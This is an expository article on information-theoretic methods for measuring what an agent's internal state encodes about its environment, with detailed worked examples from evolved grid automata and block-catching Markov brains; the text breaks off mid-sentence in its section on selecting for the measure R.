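# Information-theoretic methods for reading what an agent's internal state encodes about its environment

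## Sensors, internal states, the world and the information they share

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings, updates an internal state and acts. It can be a simulated creature with sixteen binary nodes or a neural network with millions of weights. Watching only its behaviour reveals little about what the internal state encodes. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, offers a way to measure this encoding. Its central quantity, mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers apply it to agents by treating the environment, the sensors and the internal state as random variables.

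Interest in such measurements comes partly from a dispute over whether agents need internal models. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that they do not, and that a robot does better with layers of behaviour coupled directly to the world. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) replied that this approach had stalled on problems that require past information or context, and proposed measuring how much of its environment an agent represents.

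### The agent as a loop

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004), in *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, describe the agent as a cycle that repeats at every time step. The world produces a sensor state S, which is whatever the agent's sensors register at that moment. The controller combines S with its internal state M (its memory cells, hidden units or activations) and produces an action A and a new internal state:

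(Sₜ, Mₜ) → (Aₜ, Mₜ₊₁)

The action changes the world, the changed world produces the next sensor state, and so on. The last variable is the world variable E, a feature of the environment that the experimenter chooses, such as whether a block is large or small.

These methods require choosing a boundary between the agent and its environment. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, takes the boundary to depend on the observer and requires only that one can draw it. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, draw it tightly around the controller. They assign noise in a robot's camera or motors to the environment because the controller has access only to the signal it receives and the command it sends.

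### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A variable that always takes the same value has an entropy of 0 bits.

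Conditional entropy, H(E|M), is the average uncertainty about E that remains for someone who knows M. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

I(E;M) = H(E) − H(E|M) = Σ p(e,m) log₂ [ p(e,m) / (p(e) p(m)) ]

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It cannot exceed either variable's entropy, so a controller with three binary memory cells carries at most 3 bits about anything. It is also symmetric, with I(E;M) equal to I(M;E), so its value alone does not show whether the world shaped the internal state or the agent's actions shaped the world.

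Suppose that a block is large or small with equal probability, and that one memory cell matches its size 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Before anyone looks at the cell, the uncertainty about the block is 1 bit. After a look, one answer has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, whichever value the cell shows. The remaining uncertainty is

0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

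and the cell carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the block. MacKay (2003) reaches the same figure, rounded to 0.53, in his textbook treatment of a noisy disk drive that flips one bit in ten. There it is the drive's capacity, the highest rate at which it can store data with an error rate as low as one likes.

Bits and accuracy are different scales, as other match rates for the same cell show:

| How often the cell matches | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information carried (bits) |
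|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 |

A cell that matches only 10% of the time also carries 0.531 bits, because anyone who knows the match rate can invert the cell's state and be right 90% of the time.

### Taking the sensors into account

A high value of I(E;M) may mean very little. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera, whose stored image has a great deal of information in common with the scene only because the camera copies whatever falls on its chip. To set such copies aside, one can ask how much the internal state adds for someone who already knows the sensor state. The answer is the conditional mutual information:

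I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S)

This is zero for the camera, because the sensor reading determines the stored image. It can be large for an agent that saw a block a moment ago and now sees nothing. Marstaller and colleagues call this quantity R and propose it as a measure of representation.

Conditioning on a third variable usually lowers the information between two others, when the third also carries some of what they share. Van Dijk calls this overlap redundancy. Conditioning can also raise the information. For example, a light is on the left or the right with equal probability (E), and an agent's internal state (M), set by a coin toss, determines which way it faces. The agent's one sensor (S) registers light or darkness. Neither the internal state nor the sensor alone carries any information about where the light is, but together they determine its position. If the agent faces left and senses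 darkness, the light is on the right. So I(E;M) is 0 bits while I(E;M|S) is 1 bit. Van Dijk calls this effect synergy. Because of it, one bit of I(E;M|S) can mean either that the internal state holds something the sensors lack or that the two hold it only jointly.

### What an internal state can hold at most

Mutual information obeys a law that limits every controller, whatever its design. Suppose that X influences Z only by way of Y, so that Z is independent of X for anyone who knows Y. The data processing inequality then holds:

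I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof starts from the fact that someone who knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so H(X|Y,Z) = H(X|Y). Taking Y away leaves the uncertainty about X the same or increases it, so H(X|Z) ≥ H(X|Y). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that processing Y into Z can lose information about X but cannot add any.

For an agent, the role of Y falls to its history, the full record of observations and actions up to the present. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent sees the state of the world only in part), show how to unroll the internal state. Start with the first observation, apply the update rule to the result together with the next action and observation, and continue. The outcome is a function that compresses the whole history Hₜ into Mₜ. The world therefore reaches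 the internal state only through the history, and

I(E;Mₜ) ≤ I(E;Hₜ)

The update may include random noise, as long as the noise is independent of everything else. The bound also assumes that every run begins from the same internal state. If a designer loads a different map into the controller for each building, the starting state M₀ also carries information about the environment, and the right-hand side becomes I(E;Hₜ,M₀).

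Actions belong in the history because they can also be informative. An agent with no sensors that tosses a coin to decide whether to open a door or leave it shut can hold a full bit of information about the door if it stores what it did. Biehl and colleagues point out that a separate record of actions matters only when the choice of action is partly random. Otherwise, the previous internal state already determines the action.

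How close a controller comes to the bound depends on what it keeps. Biehl and colleagues consider a perfect memory, which loses nothing because it appends every sensor value and action to a growing list. A controller that keeps only the last few observations loses any information that only earlier ones supplied. Klyubin and colleagues compare the information their evolved controllers retain about a starting position with the bound set by the accumulated sensor readings.

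An agent can also perform well while storing very little information in its internal state. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) prove that certain observations, called artifacts, reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In their experiments, agents that could observe spatial paths needed less memory to learn a well-performing policy. This is compatible with the inequality, since information in the environment has to come back through the sensors before the internal state can hold it. A low value of I(E;M) is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks access to E.

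### Where the probabilities come from

All of these formulas need probabilities, which the experimenter gets by running the agent through a set of situations and recording the world, sensors and internal state together at every time step. Marstaller and colleagues do this with simulated agents that catch small blocks and avoid large ones. They log all sixteen nodes of the controller alongside the state of the environment, count how often each combination occurs, and use the frequencies as probabilities. With a small deterministic controller and a complete list of situations, the results are exact for that list. A large network with continuous activations has far too many possible states to count this way, so the information has to be estimated.

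The test ensemble is the set of situations with their frequencies, and every figure in bits depends on it. The memory cell that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.531 bits when large and small blocks are equally common. If nine blocks in ten are large, the same cell carries about 0.211 bits, because there is less uncertainty to remove. If all blocks are large, it carries nothing. A broken cell stuck on "large" would also carry nothing, even though it would match the block 90% of the time when nine blocks in ten are large.

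Accidental correlations are a more serious problem. If every large block in the test falls to the right and every small block to the left, a cell that tracks only direction will also predict size perfectly. The block-catching task avoids this in its 80 starting conditions, which combine each of twenty positions with both sizes and both directions of fall.

The choice of world variable also depends on the experimenter. Each of those 80 starts runs for 20 time steps, giving 1,600 possible states of the world, which Marstaller and colleagues reduce to four yes-or-no features. They concede that they chose the features they believe to be salient, so an agent might track something they didn't think to include.

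How much information an agent's policy carries about its world depends on which worlds were possible to begin with, and how probable each was. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate this information for an optimal policy, a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. Their world has n states with m possible actions in each, and every set of transition probabilities is equally likely at the outset. Swapping the labels of actions turns a world where one policy is optimal into a world where another is, so each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions. The result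 holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for any prior that relabelling the actions leaves unchanged. If only one world were possible, the same policy could still be optimal in it but would carry 0 bits about it, because there would be no uncertainty to reduce.

The same is true of anything evolution or training has built into a controller. If blocks always fall at one speed, an agent may depend heavily on that speed, but this dependence won't show up in the mutual information until the experimenter varies the speed.

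### Presence, extraction and use

Mutual information shows only whether an agent's internal state contains information about the environment, not whether that information can easily be extracted or whether the agent uses it.

How easily information can be extracted from a controller depends on how the controller stores it. For example, one memory cell might hold the result of a fair coin toss, while another holds the same value if the block is large and the opposite value if it is small. Each cell alone carries 0 bits about the block's size, but the pair carries 1 bit, as much as a single cell that recorded the size directly. Mutual information is therefore the same for both ways of storing the bit. More generally, any reversible scrambling of the internal state leaves I(E;M) unchanged, because by the data processing inequality neither the scrambling nor its reversal can add information.

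The difference affects how well a probe performs. A probe is a model, often a very simple one, that an experimenter trains to predict a world variable from a network's activations and then tests on fresh cases. In the coin-toss scheme, a probe that compares a weighted sum of cell values with a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a probe that can check whether two cells agree gets all four. The information that a restricted family of predictors, such as the weighted-sum probes, can extract is called usable information.

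Recordings of an undisturbed agent are not enough to establish whether the information affects what the agent does. A cell may track the size of every block perfectly yet have no connection to the motors. To test this, the experimenter intervenes by setting a variable to a chosen value, for instance switching the cell from "small" to "large" while a block is falling, and observes what changes. If the agent avoids a small block that it would otherwise have caught, the cell influences the decision. If nothing changes, the cell may have no effect, or another cell may hold a copy of the information that preserves the behaviour.

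## An evolved automaton that remembers where it started

Klyubin and colleagues asked how much a very small controller can retain about its past. Their agent moves on an infinite square grid, one cell at a time, north, east, south or west. A source at the centre emits a signal that weakens with distance. The agent's only sensor reports which of the four neighbouring cells has the strongest signal, with ties broken at random. The controller is a finite-state automaton, in effect a lookup table that lists a move and the next internal state for each combination of sensor reading and current internal state. After a fixed number of steps, the final internal state should hold as much information as possible about the agent's starting cell.

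A single sensor reading says little about the agent's position. The sensor reports "west" throughout a triangle that widens eastwards from the source, and on the diagonals, where two neighbours tie, it reports either of two directions. If the agent starts somewhere in a 5 by 5 square around the source, identifying its starting cell takes log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. The first reading has four equally likely directions and so carries 2 bits, of which an average of 0.4 is noise from the ties, leaving 1.6 bits about position. The controller has to accumulate readings over time to get the rest.

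### The loop as a Bayesian network

Klyubin and colleagues draw the perception-action loop as a Bayesian network, a diagram of random variables and arrows in which each variable depends directly only on those with arrows into it. To the controller's own step, (Sₜ, Mₜ) → (Aₜ, Mₜ₊₁), the network adds the world's side:

Rₜ → Sₜ

(Rₜ, Aₜ) → Rₜ₊₁

Here R is the agent's position on the grid, not the measure of representation also written R. No arrow runs from position to memory, so the world can affect the internal state only through the sensor. Some of the information in the controller's memory can also pass through its move into the agent's position and return in later sensor readings.

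The quantity to maximise is I(R₀;Mₜ′), the mutual information between the starting position and the internal state after t′ steps.

### Injected information

Mutual information by itself shows only that two variables are correlated. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, point out that two parts of a system may share information merely because they have a common past. If one coin toss sets two memory cells to the same value, the cells share 1 bit, but neither influences the other.

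The grid experiment excludes this by design. The experimenter draws the starting position at random, with every cell in the square equally likely, and always starts the controller in state 1. Nothing in the agent's past could have caused the draw, and no earlier event could have set both the position and the memory. The final state comes after the draw, so it cannot have caused it either. Any mutual information between R₀ and Mₜ′ must therefore have flowed from the starting position into the memory, and cannot have arisen because the agent drives its surroundings. Klyubin and colleagues call this injecting information. Ay and Polani compare it to tracing a river with a dye that does not normally occur in the water.

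Injection is a form of intervention, which in most systems means disconnecting a variable from whatever normally determines it. Nothing in the causal graph determines the starting position, so there is no connection to remove, and the mutual information equals the causal flow that Ay and Polani define.

Information flow differs from a river in other ways. A little dye doesn't change the river, and flows of water add up, but flows of information don't add up, and an intervention meant to trace them can change them. Suppose that a coin toss sets two cells to the same value and a third cell registers whether they differ. The third cell always registers "same", so it carries no information about the coin. If an experimenter holds one of the two cells at a fixed value, the third cell carries the full bit. The intervention reveals a pathway that carried no information in the undisturbed system.

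### Evolving the controller

A controller with eight internal states needs a table of 4 × 8 = 32 entries. Each entry can be any of 32 combinations of move and next state, which gives 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, possible tables. Klyubin and colleagues search them by mutation and selection:

- They start with five random controllers and score each by its value of I(R₀;Mₜ′).
- In every generation they keep the five best, and each of these produces five offspring through random changes to its table.
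- The number of changes is random, with an upper limit that climbs from 1 to 20 and then starts again, so that small refinements alternate with large jumps.
- They skip any controller that they have already scored.

A thousand generations of this search cover at most about 25,000 tables, so it may not find the best one. The score used for selection is also the information that the experiment measures. High values therefore show how much information about its starting position such a small automaton can encode when selected only for that, not that agents would encode it without such selection.

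In the first runs, the agent started in the 5 by 5 square and moved for five steps. Klyubin and colleagues evolved two populations of controllers. Controllers in one population had to move the agent wherever the sensor pointed, while those in the other had no such constraint.

A good argument for following the gradient is that it lets nearly all the information about the starting cell pass through the sensor. The agent's moves are then identical to its readings, so the readings add up to its total displacement. Every cell in the square is within four moves of the source, so after five steps the agent is at the source or right beside it, and its displacement almost determines where it started. The agent still has to fit this information into a few internal states.

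The unconstrained controllers nevertheless did clearly better. When a controller has to follow the gradient, its memory cannot affect its actions. An unconstrained controller can use its internal state to determine where it goes next, and therefore which readings it receives.

### The information bottleneck as a bound

A controller with |M| internal states can retain at most log₂ |M| bits about its starting cell. By the data processing inequality, it also cannot retain more information about that cell than its accumulated readings contain. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, combines these two limits. The method compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. Here, it compresses the whole sequence of readings while keeping information about the starting cell. Among all the ways of assigning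 reading sequences to |M| states, it looks for the one with the highest I(R₀;M).

No gradient-following automaton with |M| states can beat the best such assignment, because the automaton also assigns reading sequences to states. It can do worse, though, because the bottleneck assignment uses all the readings at once, while the automaton gets them one at a time and must encode each in its few states before the next arrives. The automaton also has to use the same table at every step and has no clock, so if the timing of a reading matters, it must use some of its states to keep time.

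Klyubin and colleagues could calculate this bound only for the gradient followers, which all receive the same distribution of readings. An unconstrained controller's readings depend on its own moves, so every such controller has its own limit. The researchers thought their results suggested that the gradient followers' bound may also hold for the unconstrained controllers, but those results cover only the controllers that evolution found. An agent that chooses its own route might collect readings that a gradient follower never gets, and the inequality does not rule this out.

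The most precise figure for the task comes from a later repetition with a larger start area. In *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups*, Möller and Polani (2023) started the agent in an 11 by 11 square, let it run for 15 steps and gave it eight internal states. They searched with simulated annealing, a general-purpose optimisation method, instead of evolving a population. Their example controller captured 2.906 bits of information about the starting cell, out of the 3 bits that eight states can hold. The start area has 121 cells, or 6.92 bits of uncertainty, so about 4.01 bits remain, equivalent to choosing among about sixteen equally likely cells.

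### From memory states back to starting cells

The figure of 2.906 bits doesn't reveal which facts about the start the controller keeps. To find out, Klyubin and colleagues reverse the question. For each final internal state m, they work out how probable each starting cell is:

p(r₀|m) = p(m|r₀) p(r₀) / p(m)

All starting cells are equally likely, so the probability that a run ending in state m started in a given cell is proportional to how often runs from that cell end in m. Shading the grid by these probabilities gives one map per internal state. Repeating the evolution with the 11 by 11 square and 15 steps gave maps large enough to read.

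The maps divide the start area into nearly separate regions, so that almost every cell leads to only one final state. In Möller and Polani's eight-state controller, the regions include a triangle north of the source, a diagonal strip to the north-east and a triangle to the east. The sensor divides the area in roughly the same way, but the controller has separate states for diagonals where the sensor is ambiguous.

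Some of the gradient followers with eight states used a less obvious scheme. One part of their internal state recorded whether the starting cell lay in the northern or southern half of the square, and another recorded the colour the cell would have if the grid were painted like a checkerboard. Klyubin and colleagues call this a factorial code because the parts record independent features, so neither feature helps to predict the other.

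The geometry makes the colour of the agent's starting cell easy to pick up. Each move takes the agent from a black cell to a white one or back. A gradient follower reaches the source from anywhere in the 11 by 11 square within ten moves, then alternates between stepping off it and stepping back on. From then on, whether it is on the source at a given moment depends only on the colour of its starting cell. The sensor gives a random direction on the source and points to the source from the cell beside it, so the controller can still detect the starting colour long after the agent has arrived.

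An experimenter choosing a world variable in advance would probably have chosen something like the half or the distance from the source. Measuring against either would have revealed little or none of the information about colour. Measuring against the complete starting position first, and drawing the maps afterwards, reveals features that nobody thought to test for. This works here because the 121 starting cells and handful of internal states are few enough to inspect one by one.

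Two agents can also carry equal amounts of information about the start but group the cells differently. Möller and Polani optimised several agents separately for the same task and obtained different maps, which differed especially in the states assigned to the diagonal cells. Rotating a controller's whole scheme by 90 degrees gives another that is just as good.

The longer study *Representations of Space and Time in the Maximization of Information Flow* (2007) again evolved finite-state automata to maximise the flow of information through the loop, and analysed the resulting implicit representations of space and time. According to *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, the group also used measures of synergy to examine whether the information about position could be split into separate factors. These measures quantify a split that a map shows visually.

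### Memory outside the controller

The arrow from memory to action lets an agent store information in the world and read it back later. Biologists call this kind of indirect communication stigmergy, and use it to explain how social insects coordinate nest building without communicating directly. In *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv evolved agents that had to store information this way.

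In the first experiment, the agent starts at the source with a random initial memory state, M₀. It runs for 15 steps. Its memory is then reset to state 1, and it runs for another 15 steps. The score is I(M₀;M₃₀), the information that the final memory state contains about the original one. The reset erases all information about M₀ from the controller, but evolution still found controllers, with between 2 and 13 states, that recovered information about it.

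The agent can't mark or move anything in this grid, so only its own position depends on M₀ at the moment of the reset. The controller moves the agent to different places for different initial states, and after the reset the gradient readings there restore some of the lost information. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to going to sleep in a particular room as a reminder of what to do in the morning.

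A second experiment used two agents and a box they could push. The box emits the same kind of signal as the source, so its position alters the gradient, but neither agent can sense the box directly. The sender runs for 15 steps and disappears. The receiver then starts at the source in state 1 and runs for 15 more. Only the position of the box connects them. At most 1 bit got through when the sender started at a random cell in the 11 by 11 square, and more got through when it always started at the source. Nearly all the evolved pairs used the same code, in which the sender leaves the box at the centre or pushes it away in one of the four compass directions. Occasionally the receiver also picked up information about where the sender had started, although the score did not reward this.

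These controllers evolved to use the environment as memory because they had no alternative. Martin and colleagues observed something similar in reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error and were rewarded only for reaching a goal on a 13 by 13 grid. Simple learners with fewer than 256 adjustable weights per action never reached the goal on an empty grid, but reached it reliably when the shortest path was visible. In another test, the agent's own movements left a slowly fading trail. Rewards rose for learners of nearly every size, and at one size, 256 weights, the trail clearly made up for a smaller capacity.

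This is weaker evidence for external memory than it may seem. Fixed landmarks also let a smaller learner match a larger one, even though they record nothing about what the agent has done, so some of the benefit may come from places being easier to tell apart. In addition, capacity here means the number of weights, not the number of bits an internal state holds about the past.

The reset experiment has neither problem, and it shows exactly how a measurement confined to the controller goes wrong. Someone who recorded only the internal state would see I(M₀;Mₜ) fall to zero at step 15 and later rise again from no visible source. Klyubin and colleagues therefore follow the position as well. The information that the two hold together is

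I(M₀;Mₜ,Rₜ) = I(M₀;Rₜ) + I(M₀;Mₜ|Rₜ)

The first term is the information the position carries, and the second is the information the memory adds once the position is known. At the reset the second term is zero, so all the information that survives is in the position. With the two agents and the box, even this sum would miss the message, because at the handover neither the receiver's memory nor its position depends on what the sender held. To detect the message, the experimenter has to think of measuring the box.

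## Block-catching agents and the representation measure R

The grid controllers retained information about their starting cell because evolution selected them for doing so. Marstaller and colleagues asked whether agents selected only for success at a task would also come to hold information about their surroundings. They evolved controllers for agents that catch small blocks and avoid large ones, then measured R = I(E;M|S). They did not select for R, so any rise in it would be a finding about the agents rather than a product of the scoring.

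### Subtracting what the sensors show

Marstaller and colleagues take their definition partly from the philosopher John Haugeland, for whom a representation stands in for something the agent's senses no longer register. A correlation between internal state and world is not enough, because even an agent that merely reacts to its sensors has one. Their digital camera fails for this reason, and also because what it stores neither depends on a goal nor affects what the camera does later. Conditioning on the sensors removes the camera's copy of the scene but does not test for a goal, so Marstaller and colleagues also check whether R correlates with success.

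They write R as the information that world and internal state share, minus the part that the sensors share too:

R = I(E;M) − I(E;M;S)

Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, reduces this to four entropies, each of which comes straight from counting recorded states. The entropy of several variables together, such as H(S,E), is the uncertainty about their combination. Since H(E|S) = H(S,E) − H(S) and H(E|M,S) = H(E,M,S) − H(S,M), subtracting the second from the first gives

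R = H(S,E) + H(S,M) − H(S) − H(E,M,S)

Four simple agents show how R behaves. In each case, E is one bit, such as whether a block is large or small, and both values are equally likely. The last agent's sensor gives a random bit S unrelated to the block, and its internal state M = E XOR S is 0 if S matches E and 1 if they differ.

| Agent | Sensor | Internal state | H(S,E) | H(S,M) | H(S) | H(E,M,S) | I(E;M) | R |
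|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | S = E | M = S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory, sensor blank | S constant | M = E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory, block still in view | S = E | M = E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scrambled memory | S random | M = E XOR S | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The camera and the agent that remembers a block still in view have the same numbers in every column, and no calculation on these recordings can tell them apart. When the sensor is covered, the camera's internal state goes blank too, but the agent's memory keeps its bit about the block's size, and the agent's R rises from 0 to 1. An R of 0 may therefore mean only that the remembered object never left the agent's view.

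The scrambled memory has the opposite problem, because R is one bit although I(E;M) is zero. The cause is the same synergy as in the agent that faced left or right of a light. Marstaller and colleagues draw the three variables as overlapping circles, with I(E;M;S) as the region in the middle. This usual picture of R doesn't work here, because I(E;M;S) = I(E;M) − R = 0 − 1 = −1 bit and a region can't have a negative area.

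Haugeland also held that a representation can be mistaken, and Marstaller and colleagues treat this as one way representations differ from sensor readings. R is an average over many situations, so it doesn't identify when a memory is wrong.

### The task and its four world bits

The agent moves along the bottom row of a world 20 cells wide and 20 high, whose left and right edges join. It has two upward-looking sensors, then a blind spot two cells wide, then two more sensors. A block two or four cells wide falls one row per time step and drifts one cell left or right as it falls. The agent catches the block if the two overlap anywhere after 20 steps.

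Because of the blind spot, only three of the eight possible sensor readings identify the block's size. A large block centred over the agent sets off both inner sensors, and a small block that half covers the blind spot sets off just one of them. The other five readings are ambiguous. For example, if only the two left-hand sensors are on, the block may be a small one directly above them or a large one in any of three positions. The agent also can't tell from a single reading which way the block is drifting. It has to combine readings from at least two moments and then move under the block or out of its way before it lands. Marstaller and colleagues report, without showing the data, that agents can solve this version of the task only with memory.

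To compute R they describe the world at each time step by four yes-or-no features:

- whether any sensor is on,
- whether the block is to the left or right of the agent,
- whether the block is large or small,
- whether it is drifting left or right.

R can refer to all four bits together or to one at a time.

The first bit, whether a sensor is on, can't contribute to R at the moment of measurement, because the sensor state already determines it and leaves no uncertainty for the internal state to remove. The maximum R is therefore 3 bits, not 4. Kirkpatrick later dropped this bit, which he describes as whether the agent is currently under the block, because preliminary work suggested that agents don't usually evolve a representation of it. But as Marstaller and colleagues define the bit, it contributes nothing to R whatever the agents do.

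### Markov brains and neural networks

Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of controller, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten hidden nodes. One kind, the Markov brain, is a network of binary nodes connected by logic gates. Each gate reads up to four nodes, looks up their combination in a table and writes the result to up to four others. The tables can be probabilistic, but in this experiment they were deterministic. A node that no gate writes to resets to 0 at the next step, so a brain must keep rewriting a bit to retain it. A genome of up to 20,000 numbers specifies the gates, and mutations alter both their tables and their wiring.

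The other kind was an artificial neural network in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. Marstaller and colleagues first tried networks with fixed layers and found that R stayed roughly constant even as the agents got better at the task. They then let evolution change the connections as well as the weights.

Every controller in a population of 100 faced all 80 starting conditions. Each correct decision multiplied its score by 1.1 and each wrong one divided it by 1.1, so turning one error into a success raised the score by 21%. Controllers reproduced in proportion to their scores for 10,000 generations, and Marstaller and colleagues repeated this 200 times for each kind of controller. At the end of each run, they traced the best agent's ancestry back to its random beginnings and computed R for every ancestor.

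The baseline was 100,000 random Markov brains and 100,000 random neural networks. The two groups did not differ in the distribution of success rates or of R, and controllers with high success rates were very rare. Later differences between Markov brains and neural networks therefore don't come from one kind starting with an advantage.

### How R relates to success

After 10,000 generations, 18 of the 200 Markov brain runs had produced an agent that made all 80 decisions correctly. No neural network did, although the best got 77 right and the average was still improving. Average R rose over the generations in both kinds of controller, and rose further in Markov brains.

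Average R and average fitness rise together, and Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness whichever system one uses. But any two quantities that evolution pushes upwards over the same 10,000 generations would rise together. A better test is to compare R and fitness across the 200 runs at their end point. Among Markov brains, the more successful agents do have higher R, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks, which runs from −1 to 1) of 0.55. Among neural networks the correlation is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fixed-layer networks also improved while their R did not change. Together, these results are evidence against a general link, since R tracks success in only one of the architectures tested.

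Predictive information provides further evidence that the Markov brains use what they store. It is the information that the sensor state at one step carries about the motor state at the next, I(Sₜ;Aₜ₊₁). In Markov brains it rose early in evolution and then fell, while the total entropy of the motors stayed fairly constant. The agents' actions must therefore have depended increasingly on something other than the latest sensor reading, which in a deterministic brain can only be the internal state. In neural networks predictive information rose slightly overall, so their actions remained closely tied to what they were sensing.

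One of the perfect Markov brains is small enough to write out in logic. Its node 6 follows the rule

node 6 (next) = NOT node 4 AND (sensor 0 OR node 6)

This is a latch. Node 6 switches on when sensor 0, at one end of the row, detects a block, and it keeps itself on after the block has left that sensor, until node 4 resets it. One of the motor nodes switches on whenever node 6 is on and sensor 0 is off, so the agent acts on the stored bit when the sensor no longer detects the block. Node 6 is about as close to Haugeland's stand-in as one node can be. The other rules have up to five terms each and are much harder to interpret. Some take input from the motor nodes, which gives the brain information about its own movements.

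R can be computed separately for each node and each world bit. In this brain, some nodes carried information mainly about one feature and others about several, and which nodes encoded which features changed during evolution. Two nodes together may also hold more information than the sum of what each holds alone, so the values of R for single nodes can't simply be added to get R for the whole brain.

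### Memory of two steps ago

An internal state may tell more about the past than about the present. Marstaller and colleagues therefore also computed the information about the world one, two and three steps earlier, still conditioning on the current sensor state:

Rₜ₋₂ = I(Eₜ₋₂;Mₜ|Sₜ)

In both architectures, R was higher for one step back than for the present, peaked at two steps back, and was lower at three. The proposed explanation for the peak is that processing takes time. The agent needs at least two steps to work out which way a block is drifting, and it has to decide soon afterwards.

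The explanation is plausible, but the peak can't come from the block's drift or size, because both stay the same throughout a fall. The internal state therefore carries exactly as much information about their values two steps back as about their current values (leaving aside the first steps of each run, which have no earlier state to compare). Only the other two bits, which record where the block was relative to the agent and whether a sensor was on, change with the lag. The sensor bit adds nothing to R in the present, because the current sensor reading already determines it, but it can contribute when R is measured against an earlier world state. Some of the rise from the present to one step back may therefore come from how the world bits are defined. The result is still good evidence that these controllers retain information about recent events, but it is weaker evidence about how they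 decide.

### A delay line scores above zero

R excludes copies of the current reading, but a controller that stores only the previous reading can still score well, even though R was meant to exclude copying.

In the block-catching world, an agent that never moves and whose internal state is always its previous sensor reading (Mₜ = Sₜ₋₁) has an R of 0.35 bits about the block's direction. At each time step there are 80 equally likely combinations of block position, size and drift. In 28 of them the reading has just changed, and each such change is possible for only one direction of drift. For example, if the outermost left-hand sensor was on and now both left-hand sensors are, the block is moving right. In the other 52 the reading is unchanged, and both directions remain equally likely. The current reading alone gives no information about direction, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing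 the internal state as well reduces this to an average of 52/80 = 0.65 bits, and R is the difference.

This agent performs poorly on the task. A small block lands on it from 7 of the 20 possible final positions and a large block misses it from 11, so the agent makes 36 correct decisions out of 80.

The delay line's 0.35 bits can fairly be counted as stored information, since the old reading is no longer in view and a competent agent has to compare it with the new one. But they don't show representation in the fuller sense that the camera argument was after, because adding a one-frame buffer to a camera doesn't give it a goal. Any Markov brain in which a gate copies a sensor into a hidden node contains such a delay line, and some randomly wired brains will have one. A positive R therefore means little until one compares it with the R of random controllers.

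### Neurons cut to one bit

The neural networks' hidden units can take any value between −1 and 1, but Marstaller and colleagues' method of computing R requires discrete states. They therefore converted every value below zero to 0 and all others to 1. They argue that this conversion cannot bias R, so they attribute the networks' lower R to their lower fitness.

They argue that R is the same whether a continuous variable is binned or not. If you divide the variable's range into 2^n narrow bins, the entropy of the binned variable is approximately a fixed quantity plus n. In the four-entropy formula, M appears once with a plus sign, in H(S,M), and once with a minus sign, in H(E,M,S), so the two n's cancel.

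The cancellation is exact only in the limit of very narrow bins, as Marstaller and colleagues say, and two bins that each cover half the range are far from that limit. Suppose a hidden unit settles at 0.2 after a small block and at 0.8 after a large one. It carries a full bit about size, but both values are above zero, so they map to the same binary state and the bit is lost. The binary state is a function of the original one, so by the data processing inequality it cannot hold more information about the world. The R reported for neural networks is therefore a lower bound on what the networks held. Markov brains lose no information this way because their nodes are already binary.

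This casts doubt on both the comparison between the two architectures and the missing correlation. The better networks may have stored more information in graded values that the cut erased. However, the predictive information suggests that the networks did rely less on memory, and the cut does not affect this measure because it involves only sensors and motors, which are discrete. Finer bins would not have easily resolved the question. The whole test contains only 1,600 moments, so with fine enough bins almost every moment would have a unique internal state that seemed to identify the world completely.

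### The choice of world bits

R also depends on what the experimenter counts as the world. The 1,600 possible moments have an entropy of 10.6 bits. Marstaller and colleagues compress them into four bits, three of which can matter. In hindsight, they think these bits capture the essential variation.

Merging world states can only lower R, for the same reason that merging internal states can. An agent with a low R may therefore still track something that E leaves out. For example, R would not include an agent's count of the rows the block still had to fall, though the agent might need that count to time its last move. Using all 1,600 states as E would avoid such omissions, but R would then count every accidental trace of the world as representation and would no longer show what the information is about.

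### Selecting for R

If R measures something that agents need, rewarding it should help evolution find better agents. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2016), in *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*, tested this. They multiplied the usual score by a bonus for R:

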